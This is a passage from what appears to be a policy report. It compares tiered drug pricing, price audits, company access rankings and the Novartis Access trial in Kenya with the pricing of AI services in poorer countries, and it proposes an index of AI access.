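| Europe | $49–56 |
| United States | $71 |

Gavi's average price works out at $4.20, 94% below the American price. But one estimate put the cost of production at $1 to $3 a dose, and Gavi's terms fixed the price for ten years, so it couldn't fall as production became cheaper. The Latin American buyers' standard contract entitled them to a supplier's lowest price, yet they paid three and a half times as much as Gavi.

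A huge discount can still leave a price well above what competition would produce. According to *Profits First, Health Second*, a 2024 commentary, Gilead charged $84,000 for a course of its hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir in the United States and $900 in Egypt, India and Pakistan. Generic companies could have sold it at a profit for $150 to $300.

Tiered pricing works better when the market is too small to attract several manufacturers. In 2001, Eli Lilly supplied capreomycin, a treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis, at $1.02 a vial. The price later rose to $4, and when Lilly stopped producing for this market, the replacement supplier quoted $8. Fewer than 50,000 patients had been approved for treatment through the scheme by 2008, so generic companies had little reason to invest. Moon and colleagues accept tiered pricing as a short-term measure in such cases.

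There is evidence that drug prices in poor countries have been high. Between 1995 and 1999, HIV drugs in 18 countries cost on average 85% of the American list price, and a fifth of the prices were above it. The economists Danzon and Towse blamed low prices in one market spreading to others. They argued that if rich countries stopped copying low prices, companies would charge poor countries about as little as a generic manufacturer would. They added that a generic company with a compulsory licence and no competitors has the same reason to overcharge as the originator.

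They are right about the lone generic supplier, and right that someone has to fund research, but their prediction about prices has held up less well. Abbott kept its lowest-tier price unchanged for seven years and reduced it only when a competitor undercut it. Tiered pricing is also applied unevenly. *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs* reports that in 2011 the prices of widely used cancer medicines varied little across Southeast Asia, although incomes differed threefold or more. Danzon (2018) herself later acknowledged that drug prices were only weakly linked to average income and that economists hadn't agreed on how to set the tiers.

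When the heads of the Global Fund and Gavi promoted an international framework for tiered prices, campaigners feared that it would leave less room for compulsory licences and generics (Ooms, Forman and colleagues, 2014, *Could international compulsory licensing reconcile tiered pricing of pharmaceuticals with the right*). That fear was reasonable, because in large markets the threat of a cheaper copy did much to keep tiered prices down.

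### Checking a price

The easiest way to audit a price is to publish it. *Cepheid Accessible Pricing*, from PFSCM, a non-profit that buys health supplies, lists the prices of the American company Cepheid's tests for public buyers in more than 140 countries. A box of 50 standard tuberculosis tests costs $398.50, or $7.97 each. A ministry that receives a higher quote can point to the list.

A published list gives only the price at the factory. MSF's *Hidden Costs* (2024) reports that shipping, duties and fees sometimes double or triple what countries pay. Local distributors may add more. The list also can't show whether a price is fair when the seller claims to make no profit, as Cepheid does for the tuberculosis test.

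The test, called Xpert, runs in a cartridge that fits Cepheid's GeneXpert machine. The cartridge initially sold for $16.86 in developing countries, according to USAID's *The Cepheid buy-down agreement* (2019). In 2012, WHO and UNITAID negotiated an upfront payment to Cepheid that lowered the price to $9.98, where it stayed for a decade. Consultants hired by MSF in 2018 estimated that each cartridge cost $3 to $4.60 to make once sales reached 10 million a year, and sales had already passed that level. More than 150 groups then campaigned for a price of $5.

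On 19 September 2023, Danaher (2023), Cepheid's parent company, announced a lower price of $7.97 per test for the Global Fund and for countries in Cepheid's access programme. It described this as Cepheid's cost, with no profit to Danaher. Danaher said Cepheid would "validate its actual cost annually with an internationally accredited third-party assessment" and adjust the price "if necessary". The Stop TB Partnership calculated that, after paying for shipping, a country with $8 million could buy 891,000 tests instead of 728,000.

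The announcement was precise about the price and the product but vague about the audit. Danaher didn't define cost, name the assessor or promise to publish anything. An adjustment could also raise the price. TB Fighters' *Days Since Danaher Promised an Audit* accuses the company of breaking a promise to publish the results, but the 2023 announcement contains no such promise.

*Revolution for A Better Way*, a page on Cepheid's website, reports that the first annual assessment "concluded that there was indeed no profit made". It doesn't name the assessor, explain the method or give any figures. The page mentions only the first assessment, although it refers to an Ebola outbreak in 2026, by which time a second should have been complete.

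A lot of money depends on the missing definition. Buyers worldwide purchased about 20 million cartridges in 2022. At that volume, the gap between $7.97 and MSF's estimate is $67 million to $99 million a year. Danaher says that estimates like MSF's relied on partial information and badly understated the cost. Danaher could be right, particularly if it counts research spending, which the consultants couldn't include because Cepheid hadn't disclosed it. But public bodies and charities had put at least $250 million into developing the technology, and a proper audit would have to decide how to credit that funding.

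MSF wanted an advisory committee of buyers, health agencies and patients' groups to oversee the audit. It also asked Danaher to publish its instructions to the auditor, the method, the raw data and the results. In March 2024, 18 investors with more than $400 billion in assets wrote to Danaher calling for transparency. Six months later, MSF reported that the investors had received no written reply. MSF also wanted the audit to cover Cepheid's other tests, most of which still cost $14.90 or more in 2026.

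Publishing raw cost data could help competitors, so Danaher has some reason to resist that request. Under the European scheme, a company could qualify by selling at no more than 15% above production cost, and an auditor acceptable to both the company and the European Commission would certify this without releasing the company's data. But the scheme did not define "production cost". Danzon and Towse also warn that a company whose price follows its costs has little reason to cut those costs.

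A competitor may now do more than the audit to lower prices. In February 2026, WHO recommended a new type of tuberculosis test, and the first one available costs $3.60. Vachaspathi (2026), in *Near Point-of-Care TB Tests*, expects the price to fall to $2.50 in the Global Fund's next round of grants. The test's two small machines cost $335 together, while the cheapest full GeneXpert system on the price list costs $9,420. In a trial with 1,380 participants, *Pulmonary Tuberculosis Detection with MiniDock MTB Using Swab Samples* found that the test detected nearly as many cases as Xpert did from sputum. It can't detect drug resistance, so clinics will still need machines like Cepheid's for follow-up. Thirteen countries were preparing to introduce the test by June 2026, according to the Global Fund's *New Rapid TB Testing to Reach 13 Countries* (2026).

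### What Indians pay for ChatGPT

India is the best place to see how AI developers price for a large, poorer market. OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus plan normally costs ₹1,999 a month there, according to وكالة خبر للأنباء's *OpenAI تتيح اشتراك ChatGPT Plus مجاناً لفترة محدودة في الهند* (2026), an Arabic news report. That is a little over $20, about what Americans paid for a ChatGPT subscription in early 2025, so Plus is hardly discounted for India. OpenAI's main cheap offer is a lesser plan, ChatGPT Go, at ₹399. To find out whether ₹399 is a tiered price, a verifier would have to compare it with the price of Go in richer countries, because a comparison with Plus would not separate a discount for India from the lower price of a lesser plan.

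Many Indians have paid nothing so far because OpenAI began giving away a year of Go on 4 November 2025, and Google and Perplexity also made free offers. Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) warns that Go renews at ₹399 a month unless users cancel. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would show advertisements to Indian users of Go and the free plan, but not to those on Plus or more expensive plans (Prokerala, *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*). OpenAI was preparing to list on the stock market at the time.

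Some subscribers who tried to cancel Go were reportedly offered three months at ₹99 a month. According to *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026), the offer could appear after a user complained about the price in a cancellation survey and named Google's Gemini as the alternative. This applies the pricing rule to individuals. A customer who is about to leave has a high e and gets a lower price, while a poorer customer who pays ₹399 without complaining gets no discount.

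These are all ordinary marketing offers, so a developer shouldn't count them towards a benefit-sharing pledge.

Developers also offer discounts by type of buyer, such as nonprofits, instead of by country. Discounts limited to one group can leave out others with a similar need. Gilead sold its antifungal drug AmBisome cheaply for visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, but people with HIV who needed it for meningitis didn't get the same discount. An AI discount for registered charities could likewise leave out a government clinic or a self-employed midwife. It could also miss private providers, which many poor people use. Moon and colleagues note that private sales made up more than 70% of the market for tuberculosis drugs in India.

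Resale is easier to control in AI than in medicines, but it can still happen. Someone in London could use an Indian account, or a local company could resell discounted API access abroad. The developer can require a local phone number or payment method, cap each account's use and check its logs for suspicious patterns. But strict checks can shut out the people the discount is for, such as a nurse who has no bank card.

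### Paying less and getting less

A medicine's label states the dose, and a regulator can test whether the pill contains it. Chatbot users often can't tell which model answered them or how much computing power it used. A developer can therefore keep the price fixed while allowing fewer messages, or switch users to a weaker model once they reach a limit.

Suppose a plan costs ₹399 a month and includes 300 answers from the best model, or ₹1.33 each. If the developer cuts the allowance to 100 answers without changing the plan's price, the price per answer triples to ₹3.99. In *Value-Based Differential Pricing*, Danzon, Towse and Mestre-Ferrandiz (2012) treat informed buyers as a condition for efficient prices in countries where people pay for their own medicines, but AI subscribers are rarely well informed.

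A verifier could test for hidden differences by buying the plan in Delhi and its equivalent in New York, then asking both the same questions throughout the month. It should record the model's score, its speed, the number of refusals and the point at which each limit took effect. It should buy the plans anonymously so that the developer can't give the verifier's accounts special treatment.

### Why a fixed AI price goes out of date

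*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and cited earlier work in which it fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on another. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* estimated that the cost of one set of coding tasks halved every 1 to 2.5 months.

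If the market price falls at a steady rate, it will eventually match any discount on a fixed model. The table shows how long that takes.

| Discount on a named model | Price falls 13-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2 months | 3.6 months | 5.2 months |
| 75% | 6.5 months | 7.2 months | 10.3 months |
| 90% | 10.8 months | 12 months | 17.2 months |

If a developer offers Malawi half price on a named model and then never changes that price, the offer may be worthless after about three months, because by then anyone could buy the same ability elsewhere for the same money. If prices keep falling at Epoch AI's rate, the frozen price would be about 85 times the market price after two years. Novartis kept the "at-cost" price of its malaria drug Coartem at $2.40 for five years and lowered it only after a generic became eligible for donors' money. An AI developer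 that did the same would soon lose its buyers to cheaper models.

These estimates measure only the cheapest way to reach a given score, and a cheap model that scores well on a test may do worse in a Malawian clinic. Users who don't know about the cheaper model or can't switch to it don't benefit from it. The estimates also don't show that the best model is getting cheaper, because developers can keep charging the same amount for each new one. Poorer countries are therefore most likely to need help with the price of the newest models, because competition lowers those prices last.

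A price promise should therefore refer to the best model available to paying customers at the time, with the same limits and speed. "Half the American price of our current best model" would still cover the best model after the developer releases a new version. It is also easier to check than a promise to sell at cost, because outsiders can see both prices. An at-cost promise would lead to the same kind of dispute over costs as Danaher's cartridges did, and would also require deciding how much of a model's training cost each country should bear.

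But a 50% discount may still leave the price unaffordable. At half price, moderate API use in Ethiopia would have cost 8.5% of monthly output per person in early 2025. If the promise had also capped the price at 2% of that output, Ethiopians would have paid about $2.10 a month instead of the full $18, a discount of 88%.

Such a cap could push the price below the developer's marginal cost, which the pricing rule never does. The developer would then lose money on every extra user, so it would have a reason to admit as few as possible. The offer would be partly a donation, and the promise would need either a minimum quantity as well as a maximum price, or a donor willing to pay the difference.

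## Company rankings

A ranking index is a regularly published score that compares companies on the same indicators. It covers most of what a company does about access, whereas a published price covers one product and a licence covers one agreement. A poor rank can also embarrass a company that has promised nothing. The longest-running example is the Access to Medicine Index. The Access to Medicine Foundation, which the Dutch entrepreneur Wim Leereveld set up in 2003, first published the index in 2008 and released the tenth edition on 10 November 2026. The founding idea was that drug companies would compete for a good rank because they care what investors, governments and their own staff think of them.

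### How the index works

The tenth Access to Medicine Index ranks 20 of the world's largest research-based drug companies, according to the Access to Medicine Foundation's *Methodology for the 2026 Access to Medicine Index*. The Foundation chose them by revenue, stock market value and the relevance of their products to poorer countries. It examined what they did about 84 diseases, conditions and pathogens in 113 countries. Countries that become too rich to qualify stay in for six years to keep trends comparable, so Guyana, now a high-income country, is still included. A separate programme covers companies that make only generics, so Cipla is not ranked.

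The Foundation uses 29 indicators in three areas:

| Area | Weight | Indicators | Examples of what earns marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance of access | 15% | 6 | Board responsibility for access; managers' incentives; ethical marketing; published figures on reach, the number of people a company says it has served |
| Research and development | 30% | 6 | Research on priority diseases; an access plan, written before launch, for getting each product to poorer countries |
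| Product delivery | 55% | 17 | Registering products; prices that take account of what people can pay; licences; reliable supply |

Each company scores between 0 and 5 on each indicator, and its overall score is the weighted average. In 2022, for example, one indicator covered "inclusive business models", which are schemes that serve very poor communities and at least cover their own costs. Under the guide for that indicator, a company got 5 for launching one scheme and expanding another, 4 for only expanding one, 3 for only launching one and 0 for neither. The guide set no minimum number of patients. *Corporate accountability in global health governance* (Milsom, Dumont-Leblond and McCoy, 2024), a critique from the United Nations University, describes these scoring rules.

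Much of the evidence comes from a survey that the companies fill in. The Access to Medicine Foundation's researchers check the answers against public sources such as drug regulators' records, patent databases and company filings, and ask for supporting documents. The Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that its staff did all the scoring for 2026, which covered June 2024 to May 2026, and that outside experts reviewed key sections of the report. *Access to hepatitis C medicines* records that an outside firm, Sustainalytics, also reviewed the companies' data in 2014.

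The Foundation revises its method for every edition. For 2026 it consulted more than 80 organisations and experts, including the companies it ranks, and a committee of 14 then approved the new method. The committee's members include the head of South Africa's medicines regulator, a WHO official and an adviser to the drug industry's international federation. The Foundation's money comes from the British and Dutch governments, three charitable foundations (Gates, Helmsley and Wellcome) and the fund manager Stewart Investors. Milsom and colleagues point out that Wellcome owned shares in Roche, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson, and that Stewart Investors owned shares in Roche. They offer no evidence that these shareholdings changed any company's score, but the Foundation doesn't publish the data an outsider would need to check.

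### How weights decide ranks

Suppose an index covers only two areas, policies and delivery. Company A has excellent policies but delivers little, while company B has ordinary policies but delivers a lot.

| | Governance | Delivery | Total at 60/40 | Total at 30/70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 5 | 2 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Company B | 3 | 4 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

Whoever sets the weights determines whether Company A or Company B ranks first, even though neither company's conduct changes. The companies tie at 3.5 with equal weights, but A leads if governance counts for 60% and B leads if it counts for 30%.

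This objection does not affect Novartis's first place in 2026, because it led in all three areas and would have come first whatever their weights. The order below it is less secure, because Sanofi, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim and Roche finished within 0.06 points of one another. In 2024, two indicators on access plans each had a weight of 6%. At that weight, one extra mark on either adds 0.06 to the total, which would have lifted Roche from joint sixth to joint fourth.

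The index's weights also reflect a view about what helps patients. *Challenges of access to medicine and the responsibility of pharmaceutical companies* describes an earlier version in which patents and licensing made up 15% of the score. By 2024 their share was about 11%. Milsom and colleagues consider such weights too low, and the history of HIV drugs supports their view, since prices fell furthest where other manufacturers were free to make copies.

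### The 2026 results

The Access to Medicine Foundation gave Novartis 3.86 and GSK 3.73, well ahead of AstraZeneca on 3.28. AbbVie came last with 1.29. GSK had led every edition up to 2022, and Novartis overtook it in 2024.

According to the Access to Medicine Foundation's *2026 Access to Medicine Index* (2026), access plans now cover 69% of products in late-stage development, up from less than a fifth in 2018. But some of the plans are limited. Among projects for non-communicable diseases that have a plan, 43% deal only with registering the product, mostly in upper-middle-income countries. Registration makes a medicine legal to sell but does not address its price. Plans for new cancer drugs cover an average of only five of 113 countries. Of the cancer products already on sale that the Foundation assessed, 74% had access strategies in lower-middle-income countries, but only 19% had them in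 low-income countries.

Companies give even less detail about who gets the medicines. Six companies now run inclusive business models, which together cover all 113 countries, and most of the six report growing reach. But the Access to Medicine Foundation says a lack of detailed figures makes the impact hard to assess. Its five best practices of 2026 include Novartis's system for measuring and reporting reach and Sanofi's country-level data.

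The companies' scores have fallen even as the number of their access plans has grown. The same 20 companies averaged 3.08 in 2022, 2.87 in 2024 and 2.59 in 2026, and 16 of them scored lower in 2026 than in 2024. Part of the decline is explained by harder assessments. For 2026 the Foundation dropped three indicators because most or all companies already did what was expected, which removed some easy marks. It has also tightened other indicators. It counted 15 companies expanding inclusive business models in 2022 but only five running them in 2024, probably because it had changed the definition. But some of the decline may be real. *Addendum to Corporate accountability in global health governance* (Milsom and McCoy, 2025) found that in 2024 companies also did worse on licensing and on research into priority diseases, where the standards had not risen.

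Changing the test makes ranks easy to misread. Bayer climbed from tenth to fifth in 2026 while its score rose only from 3.13 to 3.15, because most of the companies above it fell. A company in that position can truthfully advertise a big improvement in rank after improving very little. Companies do advertise their ranks. For example, GSK (2026) described its second place as "reinforcing commitment to responsible access".

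### Did the index change the companies?

In 2010, eight of the companies in the Access to Medicine Foundation's index had goals, targets and long-term strategies for improving access, and by 2024 all 20 did (McCoy and Milsom, 2025, *Corporate accountability*). The foundation calls its index a "catalyst for change". In an interview with Devex, its chief executive, Jayasree Iyer, credited competition between companies (Access to Medicine Foundation).

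The timing of the rise in access plans is the best evidence for this. In *Developing the latest framework to measure and incentivise pharmaceutical industry contributions*, Foundation researchers Cole, Trolle and Edwards (2018) explain that the 2018 edition was the first to score companies on access plans for all their research projects, including those they ran alone. Earlier editions gave marks only for plans covering projects run with partners. After the change, coverage more than tripled. A written plan takes little effort to produce, and a company that knows it will earn marks has a good reason to write one.

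But some of the rise since 2018 may come from the low starting point. Cole and colleagues report that in 2016, 63% of late-stage projects run with partners had at least one provision for access, as did 41% of those that companies ran alone. The 2018 edition probably counted a wider set of projects or required more of a plan, since companies are unlikely to have dropped half their plans within two years.

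The rise in coverage could also be due to the partners rather than the index. Many are public bodies or charities that require access as a condition of funding. In 2026, 95% of projects with an access-oriented partner had a plan. If companies took on more such partners, coverage would have risen even without the index. Campaigns and the threat of regulation also put pressure on companies to improve access, as McCoy and Milsom argue. In their view, companies can use the index to make changes that others forced on them look voluntary.

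Nobody has separated these causes. Milsom and colleagues found no evaluation, by the Foundation or anyone else, of the index's effect on access to medicines. A study could compare the smallest companies in the ranking with the largest ones left out. If both groups adopted access plans at the same rate, the index probably made little difference. For now, it is reasonable to believe that the index encouraged companies to write policies and plans, because it measured those and companies clearly value their rank. There is far less reason to believe that it got medicines to more patients.

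### The critics and the Foundation's reply

*Drug Companies Should Be Held More Accountable for Their Human Rights Responsibilities* (2010), an editorial in PLoS Medicine, objected that the index compared companies with one another rather than with best practice or human rights standards. If all 20 companies performed poorly, one of them would still come first. This criticism is only partly fair, because each indicator has a written scale, and Novartis came first with 3.86 out of 5, well short of full marks. But the Foundation adjusts those scales to what companies already do, and it looks at the spread of scores to judge whether its expectations are fair.

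The United Nations University researchers found the scales too lenient. In 2022 a company could get full marks for licensing with a single licence, and could earn marks for an access plan that covered one country. They also object that the index leaves out the actual prices of medicines and most lobbying and tax avoidance. The Foundation declined their invitation to comment on their 2024 analysis before publication.

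McCoy and Milsom go further, suggesting that the index may do more harm than good by giving companies a better reputation than they deserve and persuading politicians that regulation is unnecessary. They report that several campaign groups have complained of this, but describe the evidence as anecdotal. That evidence is no stronger than the Foundation's evidence that the index helps.

In its general defence, the Foundation says that companies had no agreed list of what they ought to do about access before 2008. When de Felice made the case for the index to a United Nations panel in 2016, she added that almost nothing else tracked companies' contribution to global health goals, and that involving companies in the process made them more likely to accept responsibility. These are good reasons to have an index, but not to let companies keep the underlying data private.

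The Foundation has also moved from assessing policies towards assessing results. In 2008 it used 94 indicators and, by its own account, it initially focused on commitments and processes. In 2024 it added one indicator on reach and two on the outcomes of access strategies. To earn full marks for reach in 2026, a company must publish its method, set a dated goal for all its products, show progress, and report each year by region, income group or type of disease.

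But the Foundation also stopped asking companies to measure whether patients' health improved. Companies still set their own goals for how many people to reach, and Milsom and McCoy found that the 2024 scoring ignored how ambitious those goals were. A company that aims to reach 10,000 people and succeeds could therefore outscore one that aims for 10 million and reaches 6 million.

Scoring health results directly has its own problems. *The Global Health Impact Index* estimates how much good each medicine does and credits the company that first developed it. Indian generic manufacturers supply most HIV drugs in poorer countries, so the original developer can get credit for copies it once tried to block. The index's creators acknowledge this gap and warn against treating the index as an overall judgement on any company.

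### Rankings of AI companies

AI developers already face several public scorecards. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, awards up to 100 points for what developers disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. Much of the increase came from the researchers asking developers for information before the 2024 edition. In response, each developer released details on an average of about 17 indicators that it had previously kept private. This is better evidence of a ranking changing behaviour than any available for medicines, though publishing information costs a company much less than serving a poor country.

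The average fell to about 40 in the third edition, published in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, so the fall is as hard to interpret as the one in the medicines index.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades developers on areas such as risk assessment and governance. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers got a D or D−.

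In a third exercise, in 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani turned the eight voluntary commitments that companies began making to the White House in 2023 into a detailed scoring rubric and applied it to the public record of 16 companies. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their models' weights from theft. The researchers could score only what companies had made public, so a company that scored zero may have had security measures it kept secret.

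None of the three measures whether people in poorer countries can get and use AI. The transparency index came close in its first edition, which gave a point for publishing usage by region, but a developer could have earned that point even if its figures showed no users in Malawi. The White House commitments include using AI on "society's greatest challenges", such as cancer and climate change, but set no terms for poorer countries.

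### What an AI access index could measure

An AI access index could avoid the medicines index's main weakness, its reliance on self-reported company data, because outsiders can test AI products directly. Anyone with a phone in Lilongwe can check what a chatbot costs and how well it answers in Chichewa, whereas a researcher can't easily find out how many Malawians received a particular pill. The table sketches seven indicators, with illustrative weights and thresholds.

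| Indicator | Weight | How a verifier would check it | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the developer's best model | 20% | Buy it in each country | 2% of monthly output per person, or less |
| Quality in local languages | 20% | Ask unpublished questions in 20 languages | Within 5% of the English score |
| Equal service | 15% | Compare anonymous accounts in rich and poor countries | Same model, speed and limits |
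| Money and support delivered | 15% | Confirm payments with recipients | 1% of yearly revenue reaches organisations in poorer countries |
| Delay after launch | 10% | Try to sign up in each country | 30 days or less |
| Ease of signing up | 10% | Send local testers with cheap phones and no bank card | Nine in ten succeed |
| Published use | 10% | Audit the developer's logs | Yearly figures for every country |

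A verifier could gather the evidence for 75% of this score without the developer's help. Checking payments and usage requires the developer's records. A developer that refused to supply them should get zero for those indicators, because otherwise it could withhold records without penalty.

Policies and strategies earn no marks, and most indicators can use a sliding scale. On price, for example, a developer could lose one mark for every four percentage points above the 2% threshold. The API use that cost 17% of monthly output per person in Ethiopia in early 2025 would have scored about 1.3 out of 5, or 3.4 at half the price.

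The index should also rank developers of open-weight models, since leaving them out would repeat the medicines list's omission of Cipla. For an open-weight model, the verifier would test the cheapest service that local people can buy. The index should also include a separate score for low-income countries. India has so many users that a developer could otherwise do well in the ranking while neglecting most of Africa.

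A developer shouldn't lose marks for a delay that independent security experts have approved. Developers might train their models to do well on the language tests, so the verifier would need to change the questions each year.

When the method changes, the verifier should score every company under both the old and the new version for one edition. Readers could then tell whether a lower score reflects a harder test or worse conduct, which they can't do with the medicines index. Publishing each company's range of ranks under several sets of weights would show which differences matter. For companies as close as Sanofi and Roche, a range such as "third to sixth" is more accurate than a single rank such as "fourth".

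The rankings should record whether developers kept their promises in a list separate from the score. If this counted towards the score, a developer that promised nothing, and so broke nothing, could outrank one that promised a great deal and delivered most of it. The list could follow the approach that Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani took with the White House commitments and show what each developer promised, when it was due and whether the developer delivered it.

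Even a well-designed ranking carries no penalty beyond embarrassment, and AbbVie has now come last in two consecutive editions. Buyers could add a stronger penalty. For example, a donor that pays for AI services in clinics could accept bids only from developers that score at least 3 for low-income countries. Developers with lower scores would then lose sales as well as reputation.

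## Measuring whether people benefit

The figures companies publish about an access programme can describe four things. Inputs are what the company contributes, mainly money. Outputs are the units it supplies, such as pills or AI accounts. Reach is the number of people it says it has served. Outcomes are changes in people's lives, such as better health or a higher income.

| Level | In medicines | In AI | How the figure can mislead |
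|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Money spent | Money or computing credits given | The company values its gifts at full list price |
| Outputs | Pills shipped | Accounts opened, answers generated | Pills expire in a warehouse; accounts sit unused |
| Reach | Patients served | Users served | The company picks favourable assumptions or counts people twice |
| Outcomes | Blood pressure, deaths, household spending | Correct diagnoses, exam results, income | The programme gets credit for changes that would have happened anyway |

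Reach is the easiest to inflate, because companies often calculate it instead of counting people. The Access to Medicine Foundation's *Patient centricity* (2024) examined 42 methods that 19 large drug companies use. About half of them divide the quantity of a product by what an average patient needs:

Patients reached = doses sold or donated ÷ (average daily dose × average days of treatment)

Suppose a company ships 36.5 million blood pressure pills, and patients take one a day. If the company assumes that each patient takes them for a year, it counts 100,000 people reached. If it assumes six months, it counts 200,000 from the same shipment. Seven of the companies also allow for skipped doses, which is reasonable but can raise the total too. If patients take only four pills in five, the 100,000 becomes 125,000.

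Outsiders often can't check these assumptions. Companies submitted 15 of the 42 methods partly or wholly under confidentiality agreements, and only 16 methods came with a statement of their limitations, such as counting a repeat customer twice. Some companies also count people who attended an education session. Small programmes tend to have more reliable figures. For example, the Max Foundation, a non-profit that distributes donated cancer drugs, tracks its patients individually.

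### The Novartis Access trial

In 2015 Novartis launched Novartis Access, which offered medicines for long-term illnesses at a wholesale price of $1 per treatment per month. Novartis asked researchers at Boston University to evaluate the programme in Kenya, the first country to receive it. The researchers agreed on condition that they controlled the design and published the results. Sandoz, then a Novartis subsidiary, paid for the evaluation.

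Rockers, Laing and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Novartis Access on availability and price of non-communicable disease medicines*, describe what was, to their knowledge, the first randomised trial of a drug company's access programme. They chose eight counties and randomly assigned four to the programme. Public and non-profit clinics in those four could buy a basket of 14 medicines from MEDS, a large medical supplier. The medicines treated high blood pressure, heart failure, high cholesterol, diabetes, asthma and breast cancer. Clinics in the other four counties carried on as before.

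The researchers enrolled 137 clinics and hospitals and 639 patients in late 2016. About 15 months later, they revisited 127 facilities and 571 patients. They arrived unannounced, checked the shelves and asked patients to show them the medicines they had at home. They counted medicines of every brand, because a patient benefits equally from a cheap pill whoever makes it.

| After 15 months | Programme counties | Other counties | Estimated effect (95% interval) |
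|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics stocking amlodipine, for blood pressure | 48% | 31% | Odds ratio 2.84 (1.10 to 7.37) |
| Clinics stocking metformin, for diabetes | 81% | 52% | Odds ratio 4.78 (1.44 to 15.86) |
| Share of the 14 medicines in stock | 27% | 20% | 5 points higher (1 lower to 10 higher) |
| Average price, as a multiple of an international reference price | 2.85 | 2.78 | 0.48 higher (0.92 lower to 1.88 higher) |
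| Patients with a medicine at home | 74% | 78% | Odds ratio 0.83 (0.44 to 1.57) |

In the programme counties, 33 clinics had amlodipine and 36 didn't, so the odds of a clinic having it were 0.92. In the other counties, 18 had it and 40 didn't, so the odds were 0.45. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a raw odds ratio of about 2, which rises to 2.84 after adjusting for earlier stocks and the type of clinic. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

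Only the first two results in the table are statistically significant, and both are fragile. Metformin was already available in 75% of the programme clinics at the start, compared with 50% of the others, so most of the final gap existed before the programme began. The amlodipine result is more convincing because the two groups started within two percentage points of each other. But the researchers tested many medicines, which makes a chance result more likely, and neither finding remains significant after a strict correction for that.

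Without the comparison counties, a company could have credited the programme with the whole increase in the availability of a third medicine, the blood pressure drug hydrochlorothiazide. The share of clinics stocking it rose from 19% to 86% in the programme counties, but it also rose from 19% to 69% in the counties without the programme. Monthly phone checks never found Novartis Access's own version in any clinic.

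The programme may have had an effect that the trial didn't detect. The trial had fewer patients than planned, and the interval for medicines at home is wide enough to include a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

### Why the price cut did not reach patients

By early 2018, two of the 14 medicines in the Novartis Access programme still lacked regulatory approval in Kenya, and only six had appeared in any of the programme's clinics. The programme's amlodipine was in about 12% of those clinics, and the other five medicines were each in 3% to 5%. Fewer than 5% of the clinic staff interviewed had heard of the programme from anyone other than the researchers.

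The discount also didn't apply in many of the places where patients bought medicines. MEDS supplies roughly 40% of the medicines that Kenya's public and non-profit clinics use. *Household access to non-communicable disease medicines during universal health care roll-out* (Kiragu, Rockers and colleagues, 2022) found that people in the eight counties made 51% of their purchases at private chemists and only 24% at public hospitals. Novartis had chosen public channels to keep prices low for the patients it wanted to reach, but admitted in 2017 that this reasoning had flaws. It also found that governments accustomed to buying medicines individually struggled to buy them as a bundle.

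The basket of medicines didn't fully match demand. Many patients with high blood pressure took nifedipine, which wasn't included, and five of the included medicines weren't on Kenya's national essential medicines list. According to Novartis' *Measuring and Evaluating Social Outcomes of Access Initiatives* (2020), county officials complained that some of the medicines, at a dollar a month, cost more than competing generics and that nobody had consulted them widely before the launch.

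Even making medicines free may not be enough to get more of them into people's homes. Two of the eight counties introduced public health coverage during the study period, and Kiragu and colleagues estimate that this coverage raised the share of medicines people got free by 15 percentage points. The share of medicines people had at home didn't change. This comparison wasn't randomised, but its result is consistent with the trial's. The coverage did save people money, which matters in itself. In Ng, Raskin and colleagues' (2021) *Coping with access barriers to non‐communicable disease medicines*, patients from the same counties describe selling goats and going without soap to pay for treatment. A survey that measures only whether households have medicine would count these families as successes.

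Novartis later opened the programme to private outlets and to all eight counties (Boston University, 2020). The expansion may have been good for patients, but it left no counties without the programme for comparison. In the final survey, in November 2019, 57% of patients in each original group had a medicine for every condition they reported. The researchers concluded that the programme had no major impact on access.

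Other schemes in Kenya have done better. Joosse, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues (2025), in *Availability of essential medicines for non-communicable diseases*, describe pharmacies in western Kenya that start with donated or purchased stock and sell it at a small markup to pay for the next order. Availability of eight heart medicines rose from under 30% to at least 90%, at a cost of $6.50 to $25 per patient per year. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a trial, but background trends are rarely that large. The scheme addressed stock shortages directly, whereas Novartis Access mostly addressed the wholesale price.

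The usual formula for reach would have counted every monthly pack that Novartis sold, even if the patient would otherwise have bought a generic for the same price.

### What phone surveys cost and showed

Between the first two rounds of visits, the researchers phoned the clinics every month and 400 households every three months. They visited about a tenth of those they phoned within a day of the call to check the answers. Ashigbie, Rockers and colleagues (2021) report the results in *Phone-based monitoring to evaluate health policy and program implementation in Kenya*. In the agreement scores below, 1 means a perfect match between phone and visit.

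| | Clinics | Households |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 88% | 95% |
| Cost per phone interview | $19.73 | $16.86 |
| Agreement on which medicines were available | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Agreement on prices | 0.96 | 0.47 |

A full year of phone calls, with nearly 3,400 interviews, cost about $62,000, while the first round of visits cost $190,000 for 1,020 interviews. Each interview in that round cost $186.20, about ten times as much as one by phone. The calls didn't seem to change patients' behaviour by reminding them to buy their medicines.

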